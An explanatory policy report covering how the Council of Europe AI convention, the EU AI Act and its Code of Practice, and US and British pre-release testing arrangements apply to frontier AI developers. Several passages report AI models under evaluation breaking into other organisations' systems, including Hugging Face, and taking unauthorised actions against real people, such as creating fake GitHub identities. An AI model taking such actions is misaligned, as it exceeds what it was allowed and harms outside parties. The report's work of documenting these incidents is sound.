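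The treaty does not apply to research and development on AI systems "not yet made available for use", unless testing or similar work could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The drafters intended that once a system is made available, its design and development should in principle comply as well. A developer that expects to release a model therefore can't safely ignore the treaty while building it.

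### A model that stays inside the company

Suppose a private company trains a very capable model and decides not to release it. Its own engineers use the model to write code and look for security flaws, and no government is involved.

The company would argue that it has made nothing available, because nobody outside can use the model. The explanatory report gives this argument some support. It lists "supply/making the systems available for use" separately from deployment among the stages of a system's life, which suggests that making a system available means handing it to someone else. But the engineers use the model every day, and the treaty's phrase is "available for use", not "available to the public". The treaty's aim of covering a system's whole life also favours a narrow exclusion. The French phrase, "rendus disponibles à l'utilisation", has equal authority and is just as ambiguous.

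The better argument against the company is probably that the exclusion covers only research and development. Measuring the model's abilities is research, but using it to write billing software or screen job applicants isn't, however few people have access. Using the model to help design its successor is harder to classify, because the engineers are doing research on an unfinished system with a model they already use all day.

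The treaty would also cover some genuine research. A test would probably lose the exclusion if it led to a break-in like the one at Hugging Face and the agents could reach other people's private data. The wording is less clear on whether the exclusion applies when a company believed its test environment was sealed.

If the exclusion applies, the state's declaration makes no difference. The state has almost no duties regarding this model except to exchange relevant information with other parties "as appropriate", including about risks that have arisen in research. But it can share only what it knows, and the treaty does not expressly require it to make laboratories report their internal models.

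If the exclusion does not apply, the party's obligations depend on its declaration. A party that has chosen to apply Chapters II to VI needs measures that cover the company's risk assessment, monitoring and documentation and, where appropriate, testing before the engineers first use the model. The explanatory report says testing may include giving independent auditors access. The party could still decide that testing wasn't appropriate for an internal tool, but it would have to defend that decision when reporting to the other parties. A party that has chosen "other appropriate measures" must address the risk, but guidance to laboratories or a voluntary code might be enough. If two parties disagreed about any of this, they would have to seek a settlement through negotiation or another peaceful method of their choice, as the treaty gives no court the power to decide.

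### How the choice came about

The early drafts offered no such choice. The first, from June 2022, applied to AI activities by both public and private actors and included specific provisions on providers and users of AI. It also gave individuals concrete rights, such as human review of a decision. A draft of July 2023 dropped both the direct regulation of companies and the individual rights. Every article was still provisional in the draft that the Council of Europe (2023) published that December as the basis for the final reading. The negotiations ran from June 2022 to March 2024, according to a European Commission document on EU Monitor.

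It is hard to establish who asked for the change, because the drafting group met in private and the governments' positions have never been published. Eleven states from outside the Council of Europe took part as observers, including the United States, Canada, Japan and Israel. Critics have blamed the involvement of such states, particularly the United States, for weakening the text. The United States is home to most of the leading developers and had an obvious interest in the outcome, but that does not prove it wrote the clause.

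The European Union had less need for a looser option. Presno Linera and Meuwese point out in *Regulating AI from Europe* (2025) that the EU was completing its own AI Act at almost the same time, so it could accept duties on private developers that its law would already cover. Norway committed to the stricter option on the day the treaty opened for signature.

The official case for flexibility is that governments know their own legal systems and should choose the means. A 2020 feasibility study recommended considering a general "framework" treaty, partly because detailed duties might be premature or obstruct innovation, and partly because more states would agree to be bound. The drafters also expected parties that chose other measures to change their approach as their regulation of companies developed. When North Macedonia signed in May 2026, its justice minister, Igor Filkov, welcomed the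 freedom to adapt measures to national institutions, according to Meta.mk's *Македонија ја потпиша Рамковната конвенција на Советот на Европа за вештачка интелигенција*.

Critics see this freedom as a loophole. The Loop's *What the Council of Europe’s new treaty tells us* calls the treaty a commendable achievement but describes the choice as "a get-out clause for the private sector". Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, praises the treaty's flexible principles but expects the exemption of most private activity to limit its effect. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, pressed governments to commit to covering companies fully, according to the encyclopedia article *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*.

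The convention requires every party to address risks from private actors in some way, so "exemption" is too strong a word. But a government that relied on weak voluntary measures might leave its companies about as free as an exemption would. The flexibility was meant to attract states that would have refused a stricter treaty. It may have helped win the American signature, but the United States has not ratified the convention and so has no obligations under Article 3 yet.

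### Ratification and the ten developers

By 23 October 2026, Overheid.nl listed 20 states and the European Union as signatories to the convention. Only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May 2026. The European Parliament had already consented by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The Council of Europe's *Framework Convention Marks Two Years* (2026) calls the EU the treaty's first party. This is slightly premature, since the treaty is not in force and so does not yet bind the EU.

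Five signatories, including at least three member states of the Council of Europe, must ratify the treaty before it can take effect. The EU counts towards the five but is not a member state, so three of the next four ratifications must come from members. The treaty enters into force at least three months after these conditions are met. If the fifth ratification arrived on 10 December 2026, the treaty would enter into force on 1 April 2027.

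Ratification often needs a vote in parliament and a review of domestic law, which is one reason for the delay. Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026) suggests that governments may also be delaying because they are wary of the Conference of the Parties, which could gradually build up shared expectations about what the treaty requires. The article also reports international lawyer Mujib Jimoh's view that the treaty is "expressive hard law", binding in form but so far mainly a signal of support. Signing still legally obliges a government not to defeat the treaty's object and purpose while it decides whether to ratify, but it would be hard to show that a government had done so merely by leaving its AI developers alone.

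Only three signatories have made declarations about private actors. Norway will apply Chapters II to VI to them, Ukraine will take other measures, and the EU will apply the chapters through its AI Act to companies that sell, supply or use AI systems in the Union. The United States and the United Kingdom haven't made declarations and don't have to until they ratify.

| Developer | Home | Position of the home government |
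|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon | United States | Signed in September 2024, not ratified |
| Mistral | France | Has not signed separately; the EU has ratified |
| DeepSeek, Zhipu | China | Took no part in the negotiations and has not signed |

The EU has ratified the convention, but no state has. Mistral is the only one of the ten developers based in the EU. The treaty can still cover the American developers, because the EU's declaration depends on where a company sells or uses its systems, not on where it is headquartered. Microsoft has a cooperation agreement with the Council of Europe (2026) on human rights and AI, but it is not a party to the treaty, which only states and the EU can join.

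China did not help draft the treaty, so it could join only after the treaty entered into force and every existing party consented to inviting it.

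## The EU Code of Practice and the firms that did not sign it

The European Union plans to apply the Council of Europe convention to companies through its AI Act. The Act is a regulation, a kind of EU law that binds companies directly, so it applies to developers whether or not they agree to it. Its duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces these duties through its AI Office. It gained the power to impose fines a year after they took effect.

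The Act describes these duties only briefly. Developers of the most advanced models must evaluate them, assess and reduce "systemic risks", report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Independent experts drafted a separate Code of Practice that sets out how a company might do this, and the European Commission released it on 10 July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. According to the Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission and the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way for companies to demonstrate compliance.

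Companies choose whether to sign the Code, but the Act applies to them either way. Under the Code's own terms, adhering to it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. The Code is a stopgap until the EU finishes technical standards, which will give companies that follow them a legal presumption of compliance.

### Which models the Act covers

The Act has one set of duties for all general-purpose models and a second set for those "with systemic risk". The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) normally treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (single arithmetic calculations) and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. A model that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose, however much computation went into it.

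Anyone who provides a general-purpose model in the EU must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Open-source developers are exempt from some of the documentation requirements, unless their model carries systemic risk.

A model carries systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. This is almost the Seoul wording, and it is no clearer about which capabilities count. But the Act also presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The Commission can designate a model below that threshold as carrying systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

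A developer can try to rebut the presumption, but it has to supply the evidence, and its duties continue while the Commission considers the case. It can't argue that its safeguards make the model harmless because, in the Commission's view, even a model with good safeguards still poses the risks they are meant to control.

The Bletchley Declaration left open whether the capability level that counts as "frontier" rises as models improve. The Commission reads the AI Act's equivalent as a level that rises over time. This reading doesn't bind companies, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but it indicates how the Commission will enforce the Act. The Commission can also change the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold as the technology changes.

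### The threshold in numbers

The guidelines offer a simple way to estimate training compute for a typical large language model that uses all its parameters on every piece of text. The estimate is six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens (the word fragments the model learns from). The table applies this formula to four invented cases.

| Case | Operations | Result |
|---|---|---|
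| A developer trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens | 6 × 10¹¹ × (2 × 10¹³) = 1.2 × 10²⁵ | Presumed to carry systemic risk |
| A developer trains a model with 30 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens | 6 × (3 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 2.7 × 10²⁴ | General-purpose, but below the systemic-risk line |
| Another company trains the 100-billion-parameter model further, on 200 billion tokens | 6 × 10¹¹ × (2 × 10¹¹) = 1.2 × 10²³, or 1% of the original | The company does not become a provider |
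| Another company trains the same model further, on 7 trillion tokens | 6 × 10¹¹ × (7 × 10¹²) = 4.2 × 10²⁴, or 35% of the original | The company becomes the provider of the modified model |

The developer of the 100-billion-parameter model has to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will cross the 10²⁵-operation threshold. Developers will often know this before training starts, because they plan their use of computing power in advance. They can also estimate the total from their hardware. For example, 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips running at half their peak speed would reach that threshold in about 23 days.

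Estimates only have to be accurate to within 30%, so a developer could in good faith report 8 × 10²⁴ when the true figure was 1.04 × 10²⁵, just over the threshold.

The rules on which computation to count leave a larger gap. In distillation, a developer trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one. The developer must count the computation used to generate private training data, but not the computation used to train the larger model. A distilled model could therefore be nearly as capable as frontier models while staying well below the threshold of 10²⁵ floating-point operations. The Commission would then have to rely on its power to designate it as a model with systemic risk.

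A company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the modified version if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the 100-billion-parameter model, that is 4 × 10²⁴ operations, or training on about 6.7 trillion tokens. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, and the original model carries systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations. A company that exceeds the threshold takes on the full safety duties for the modified model and must notify the European Commission. The Commission describes this as exceptional in its answers to common questions, and most fine-tuning uses far too little compute to qualify.

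The one-third rule works badly when a company trains a model to stop refusing dangerous requests, because this takes very little computation but can make the model much riskier. But the guidelines call the one-third figure "indicative", and their underlying test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Removing the safeguards would arguably meet that test, so the Commission might still treat the company as a provider.

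### Who defines the Code's terms

The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) applies only to models with systemic risk. It defines more of its terms than the Seoul commitments did, but the meaning of the most important term still depends on each company.

The Act defines systemic risk broadly. The risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale. The Code then names four risks that every signatory must assess:

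- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of human control over a model
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers.

Signatories must also look for others, such as risks to privacy or critical infrastructure, but they can't drop any of the four.

Each signatory decides whether a risk is acceptable by its own criteria, which it explains in a safety framework. It promises to develop, release or use a model only if the risks meet those criteria. This is much as companies define "intolerable" risk under the Seoul commitments, but the Code limits their choice more tightly. For the four named risks, a company must set measurable tiers based on what the model can do, including at least one that the model hasn't reached. xAI's 2025 threshold for biological weapons would not be enough on its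 own because it measured safeguards, not capability.

The AI Office receives the unredacted framework and a report on each model explaining why the company considers the risks acceptable. Under the Code, the office can't write a company's tiers, but if it thinks they are too lax, it can ask for more information, test the model or request further safeguards under the Act. Any dispute would then be about the legal duty to mitigate systemic risk, and a company couldn't win it just by showing that it had followed its own framework.

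The chapter even defines "appropriate", which it uses throughout, as suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risk, whether through best practices, the state of the art or something more innovative. Engineers could still disagree about what that requires, but a company can't simply do whatever it finds convenient.

The Code also defines an "independent external" evaluator as one that has no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer and is free to reach its own conclusions. It is less clear when payment becomes dependence. One contract among many probably doesn't count, but a small testing firm that earns most of its income from one developer would find it harder to show that it is independent.

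Signatories must use such evaluators before releasing a model, with two exceptions. One applies if a company has searched early, for instance through a public call lasting 20 business days, and found no one qualified. The company must then allow for the extra uncertainty when judging the risk. The Commission has promised to take into account that outside evaluation is a young field, so it may not be strict about this exception at first.

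The other exception is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. For each risk, the company must foresee no materially different way for harm to occur, and the new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences. The company must also know of no other difference that would materially increase the risk. A model that meets these conditions for all its risks needs no outside evaluation, and the company doesn't have to publish a summary of its report on the model. The company still sends the AI Office that report, including its reasons for claiming the exception.

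This would have helped in the dispute over whether GPT-4.1 was a frontier model. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the leaders of the drafting group named OpenAI's o3 as an example of a model that carries systemic risk. If OpenAI released a weaker model under the Code today, it could name o3 as the reference, but it would have to support the comparison with benchmark scores. Strong programming scores might invalidate the comparison for cyberattack risk, even if it held for biological weapons risk.

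The exception is weak because a model that was on the market before the Code came out can serve as a reference without having gone through the Code's full assessment, provided there are no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. A new model may therefore be judged acceptably safe by comparison with one that received much less scrutiny.

### Who signed and who refused

The European Commission announced 26 early signatories to the Code of Practice on 1 August 2025, according to Kroet (2025). By September 2026 its list included 21 companies, plus xAI, which signed only one chapter. There is no explanation on the list for the difference. Many of the listed companies are European firms with no model near the frontier.

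| Developer | Position in September 2026 |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral | Signed the whole Code |
| xAI | Signed only the Safety and Security chapter |
| Meta | Refused to sign |
| DeepSeek, Zhipu | Have not signed |

Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign the Code, PPC Land reported. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, argued that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the AI Act.

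He was right about some of the details. The Act requires companies to evaluate their models but mentions independent outside testing only as an option, while the Code makes it the default. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, instead described the chapter as a minimum standard of practice that might shape expectations elsewhere. Meta, like any company that thinks a measure exceeds the law, can decline to sign and comply in another way. The complaint about uncertainty is harder to accept, because without the Code a developer has only the Act's brief wording to follow.

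xAI took a middle course. It said that it supported AI safety but considered the copyright chapter an overreach and other parts of the rules harmful to innovation. It must therefore prove in some other way that it meets the Act's requirements on transparency and copyright.

No major Chinese developer is on the list of signatories. DeepSeek, Zhipu, Alibaba and MiniMax are all absent, and none appears to have publicly explained why. The Act still covers any general-purpose model they offer in the EU, including one they upload to a public repository. A provider from outside the EU must also appoint a representative there, unless it qualifies for the open-source exemption.

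A Chinese developer may still have fewer obligations than its reputation suggests. DeepSeek reported that it trained its December 2024 model, V3, on 14.8 trillion tokens, with 37 billion parameters active at a time. With the active parameters, the formula gives roughly 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, about a third of the systemic-risk threshold. V3 also predates the Act's duties for general-purpose models, and providers of these older models have until August 2027 to comply. Newer models have no grace period, and some may exceed the threshold.

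If so, their developers may have a lot of work to do. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute (2025) compared eight developers' safety frameworks with the Code. It could cite published frameworks for Meta and xAI, but none for DeepSeek, Zhipu (under its Z.ai brand) or Alibaba.

Companies that did not sign can also weaken the Code's requirements for signatories. The Code's security duties don't apply to a model that is less capable than one whose parameters anyone can download. If one of these companies releases a very capable model's parameters, the Code no longer requires signatories to protect their weaker models against theft. This exemption makes some sense, since a thief would gain little by stealing those models.

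### What a company loses by not signing

Meta did not sign the EU Code of Practice, but when it offers a general-purpose model on the EU market, it has the same duties as a company that signed and faces the same maximum fine. A company that does not join a purely voluntary pledge, such as the Seoul commitments, has no obligations under it.

Signing the Code changes how a company proves that it complies with the Act. The Commission focuses on whether signatories follow the Code, and it may take that into account when setting a fine. A company that hasn't signed has to explain its own measures and is expected to show how they satisfy the Act, for example by comparing them with the Code point by point. According to the guidelines, it may also face more requests for information and for access to its models. So Meta will probably still have to discuss the Code whenever it justifies doing something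 else.

Signatories also belong to a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, that works on applying the Code consistently. There they can try to influence how the office interprets the unclear terms. Firms that did not sign lack that opportunity, but they can still challenge the Commission's interpretation of the Act in court.

Staying out of the EU market is a surer way to avoid the duties than refusing to sign the Code. If a developer clearly prohibits the use of its model in the EU, and another company builds the model into a product and sells it there anyway, the second company counts as the provider under the guidelines.

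A developer that keeps a model in-house may still have obligations under the EU AI Act. The Commission considers a model to be placed on the market if the developer uses it internally for processes that are essential to a service it provides to others, or that affect people's rights in the EU. A model that screens job applicants in Paris could count as placed on the market even if no customer uses it.

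### Enforcement since August 2026

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as Stan reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) noted that the EU had postponed the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems until December 2027 or later. The postponement didn't cover general-purpose models.

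The AI Office began with requests for information. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) dates the first ones to 24 August, while *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (Mondaq) gives 29 August. One set of requests concerned safety, including model security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data and had not joined informal talks with the office.

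The requests were titled "Simple request for information". Under the Act's rules for AI systems, a company can decline to answer a simple request. But Mondaq describes a separate power over providers of general-purpose models, which lets the Commission require documents that show compliance. The Commission can fine a provider for incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, and it can test the model itself if the answers are insufficient.

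OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies facing questions, had signed the Code. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) summarises a Euronews report that the AI Office had sent them requests about the summer's incidents, in which their models broke into other organisations' systems. The office had found that the documents the companies published voluntarily were insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, listed the same subjects as the August safety requests, so the two sets of requests may be the same.

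Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers the incidents. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, and the attack on Hugging Face involved experimental models in a test. But the guidelines treat a model's life as beginning with its main training run and include everything the developer does with it afterwards. The Commission has a good argument that the duties extended to the test if the company later sells the model in the EU or was testing a version of one already on sale, but a weaker argument if the model never leaves the laboratory.

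If the Act does apply, the Code requires a signatory whose model is involved in a serious cybersecurity breach to send the AI Office an initial report within five days of learning of the model's role. The limit is two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The Code also defines near misses, which signatories don't have to report separately, but they must include any related pattern of near misses when reporting a serious incident.

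The AI Office can get information from sources other than developers' own disclosures. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes an anonymous channel for people who work with model providers and a complaints procedure for companies that build products on someone else's model. The general complaints tool is open to everyone but excludes breaches of the duties on general-purpose models.

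Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam told Help Net Security that he expected more corrective orders than large fines in the first year. He thought an order to stop using a system until its owner could prove compliance might hurt more than a fine. That is plausible for a model that customers reach through its developer's servers. Such an order would matter less for a model whose parameters people have already downloaded, because the Commission can order the developer to withdraw the model but can't recall the copies.

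## US agreements with developers on testing models before release

Nobody can recall copies of a model once they have been downloaded, so the best time to find a dangerous capability is before release. In the United States, government testers get pre-release access through voluntary agreements with individual companies. In June 2026 an executive order added a second, partly secret process for models that are unusually good at hacking.

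### The agreements with individual companies

The American testing body has had three names. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, within the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In June 2025 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced plans to turn it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), according to NIST (2025). It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describes an order directing agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", and the latest name fits that order.

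The institute made its first agreements in August 2024, with OpenAI and Anthropic. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes the main promise, access to "major new models from each company prior to and following their public release". The agreements also covered joint safety assessments and research into reducing risks, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*.

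On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased advanced models. Developers often supply a version with reduced safeguards or none, so that evaluators can see what the model could do if someone got around its safeguards. Experts from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified environments. CAISI said that earlier partnerships had been renegotiated to reflect its new instructions. It didn't name the companies, but The Decoder takes them to be OpenAI and Anthropic.

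The government announced these agreements but doesn't appear to have published their full texts, so outsiders know them mainly from press releases. The part that the Congressional Research Service quotes doesn't define "major new models." A company that adapts its main model for biologists could argue that the result isn't a major new model, even if it answers many more dangerous questions. The quoted part also sets no minimum time for testing, so a company could comply with its wording by giving access the day before release, which would leave testers almost no time.

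### What happens if testers find a danger

If CAISI's testers found that an unreleased model could break into a power company's control systems, they would tell the developer, which could retrain the model, add a filter, restrict access or release it unchanged. CAISI's announcement refers to "driving voluntary product improvements" and mentions no power to delay a release. The developer would decide, much as it does under the Seoul commitments, except that the government would also know about the model's capability.

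That knowledge can matter because the government has powers outside the agreements. In June 2026 it placed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which effectively took them off the market. It then worked with Anthropic on their security before they became available again, according to Forlini (2026) in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, says the shutdown lasted 19 days and cut off Anthropic's customers without warning. She argues that the companies probably cooperate because they expect resisting to be worse for them.

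A company can refuse to have its model tested without breaking any promise, but the government may still restrict the model. The export controls show that the government can stop or reverse a release when it finds a legal basis outside the testing agreements. No public evidence links the controls to a finding under Anthropic's agreement, and it would be wrong to treat them as a penalty for failing a test.

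### Which models the executive order covers

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It directs several agencies to create a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at cyber operations, and to design a voluntary framework that gives the government early access to the most capable models, both within 60 days.

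The order calls these "covered frontier models" and leaves the agencies to decide how capable a model must be to count. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which is responsible for electronic intelligence and for protecting military networks, determines which models meet that threshold. The director must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of the federal cybersecurity agency, among others, but none of them can veto the decision.

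The test covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help design a pathogen but had mediocre hacking ability would fall outside the order. The testing centre could still examine it under an agreement with its developer, since NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists biosecurity and chemical weapons among the centre's subjects. The order doesn't specify how the two processes relate, or whether a company that has given its model to the centre must also offer it to the NSA. OpenAI asked the administration to give the Commerce Department's specialists a central role in any cyber testing, according to Khaleej Times' *Meta, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI to meet Trump officials about AI safety testing* (2026).

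The order says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing or clearance before release. Some officials had earlier compared the planned oversight to an "FDA for AI", referring to the agency that approves medicines, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. The disclaimer rules out such a system under this order, but the government keeps its existing powers under other laws, including the export controls it used on Anthropic.

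Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, welcomed the voluntary approach but worried about the NSA director's discretion. He warns in O'Brien (2026), *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*, that the government could "weaponize" the policy against a company it is fighting with, such as Anthropic, which was in a legal dispute with the Pentagon at the time. The concern is reasonable because, without a public threshold, a company singled out for review would struggle to show that a similar model had not been reviewed.

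### When the 30 days begin and end

Trump had planned to sign an earlier version on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, saying he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China. That draft allowed the government up to 90 days with a model, and some industry officials had pushed for 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR. The limit in the signed order is 30 days. BGR's Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President Vance, called the reduction a minor win for the industry and thought the rest of the order was substantially the same as the draft.

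Under the executive order, the 30 days end on the date developers "plan to release such models to other trusted partners". These partners are organisations that get a model early so that they can strengthen their defences. The order mentions critical infrastructure but doesn't define who qualifies as a trusted partner. Many summaries misstate when the 30 days end. O'Brien describes a review of up to a month before a model's public release, and EY's *Executive order on "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security"* (2026) says only that it comes before the models "are released".

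The difference can be weeks, for example when a developer plans to give its model to selected banks and power companies on 1 October and to the public on 22 October.

- Under the order's wording, the government can have access from 1 September at the earliest, and the 30 days end on 1 October. The public gets the model 51 days after the government did.
- If the period ran up to the public release, it would start on 22 September, only nine days before the partners received the model.

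Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* reads the order the first way and notes that the practical delay before a model reaches the open market can therefore exceed 30 days. This reading is better because it is the only one that fits the order's wording. It also fits the order's aim, since the government can look for dangers before anyone else has the model, and the partners can then repair their systems before the public gets the model.

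The phrase "up to" sets a maximum but no minimum, so a developer that offered five days would still be using the process the order describes. Access actually starts on the day the developer hands over the model. If the developer postpones the partner release after the review has begun, the order doesn't specify whether access stops after 30 days or continues until the new date. If the developer plans no partner release, there is no date to count back from, although the public release date would be the obvious substitute.

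The order also doesn't say what happens if the government hasn't finished by day 30. Since clearance isn't required, the developer can presumably go ahead. De Mooy argues that the two-week restricted rollout of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 showed how little anyone had settled about when the time limit starts, what justifies extending it and what happens when it expires. That rollout took place before the framework was complete, so the agencies may have settled some of these questions since. De Mooy proposes a rule that a developer can release its model when the time expires, unless the government invokes a specific legal power and states its reasons.

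The American AI Security Act, a bill that Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced in Congress on 10 November 2026, would require the NSA to review covered models. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the NSA would have 30 days for each review and could add another 30. A developer would generally have to follow the NSA's recommendations before deployment, but could proceed if the government missed its deadline. The bill also covers biological, chemical and radiological weapons, which the executive order leaves out.

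### The unpublished framework

The White House said on 3 August that the framework was complete, and went through it with companies the next day. Forlini reported that Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller firms attended. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, also lists Google and says the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asked which models it covers and who has seen it.

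The administration is withholding three things, for different reasons: the benchmark and threshold for covered models, the framework document, and the list of trusted partners. The order classifies the benchmarking process, and Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that the threshold is also classified. The order does not classify the framework document. De Mooy counts roughly 100 organisations with access so far and says nobody has published the criteria for choosing them.

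Reporters have described parts of the framework based on accounts from people who attended the briefings. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) says the framework covers closed-source models, whose parameters the developer doesn't release, if they have "state-of-the-art" capabilities and pose national security risks, but that it doesn't clearly define either condition. If so, the framework adds two unclear terms to the threshold that the order told the agencies to determine. The reported limit to closed models is also absent from the order, which refers only to AI models.

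Under the framework, companies should submit a version as close to launch as possible. The model has to stay in a high-security environment, with detailed logs of who uses it, and "employees" have limited access during the review. Nolan takes "employees" to mean the developer's own staff. If that is correct, the framework would briefly restrict a company's internal use of an unreleased model, which few agreements address. It is unclear from the sources whether the restriction would apply only to the copy under review or to every copy the company has.

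Critics object that outsiders can't check any of this. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign policy institute, called the decision "baffling" in Forlini's report. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy group, complained that a rulebook for protecting the public doesn't work if only technology companies can read it. Outsiders can't tell whether the NSA skipped a model because it was harmless, was just below the threshold or was never offered by its developer. A company could also advertise that its model had completed the government's review, and customers wouldn't know what it had passed.

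Another objection to keeping the framework secret is that a large company that helped shape the draft can plan its releases around the rules, while a smaller rival may not know whether they apply to it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all commented on a draft before the deadline. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that a coalition of groups from the left and right wanted the White House to publish the framework.

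Some of the secrecy is justified. Hostile governments would learn from a published benchmark which abilities American agencies can detect, and a developer could train its model to score just under the threshold. Test tasks may also draw on real weaknesses in government networks. The Congressional Research Service adds that federal systems holding sensitive details about many models could become targets, which is a reason not to describe how the agencies protect those systems.

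None of these reasons explains why the public can't see a definition of "state-of-the-art" or the rules on extending a review. De Mooy accepts that technical detail should stay classified, but points out that the United States has for decades published the thresholds in its export controls, such as encryption key lengths, while keeping the assessment methods secret. The administration has said little in reply, though an official told Axios, "Just because things are unclassified that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them."

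### The British institute

Britain's AI Security Institute also depends on voluntary cooperation. The British government signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025 and, unlike the American government, published them. The memoranda cover economic growth and public services as well as security, and are not legally binding. In May 2026, Microsoft announced a testing and evaluation agreement with the institute alongside its American one, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI*.

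The access seems similar in practice. The institute has also tested models with some safeguards switched off, and it has worked with its American counterpart at NIST on a joint evaluation before deployment. The memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI have no equivalent of the 30-day period, so the developer and the institute arrange the timing of each test.

The two governments differ more on publication. In August 2026 the British institute disclosed that Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had taken 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during its cyber evaluations, Nolan reported. Mythos 5 took 17 of them. The behaviour included creating fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The institute had given the models internet access and turned off important safeguards, so the disclosure embarrassed the institute as well as the companies.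 The American centre was reportedly told in June to stop publishing reports on its assessments, according to De Mooy. It has evidently not stopped altogether, because its website lists an assessment of a Chinese model released later that month.

The British institute is not a regulator and can't delay a release, but it can warn the developer, inform ministers or publish its findings. Most of the companies whose models it tests are American, so the White House could weaken its position further. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) notes that it is unclear whether any foreign government can be a trusted partner, and Conner asks whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with other governments. If it does, the institute might have to wait until a covered model is public before testing it.

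### Which developers take part

| Developer | Agreement with the US testing centre |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, Anthropic | Since August 2024 |
| Google, Microsoft, xAI | Announced in May 2026 |
| Meta | Had not signed by 24 June 2026 |
| Amazon, Mistral | Not among the five companies with agreements in May 2026 |
| DeepSeek, Zhipu | Not among the five companies with agreements in May 2026 |

In late June, the White House was urging Meta to sign an agreement with the testing centre, Hale (2026) reported in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*. Meta attended the August briefing, which shows that it was willing to discuss the new framework, but that is separate from signing an agreement with the centre. It is unclear whether Meta has signed one since.

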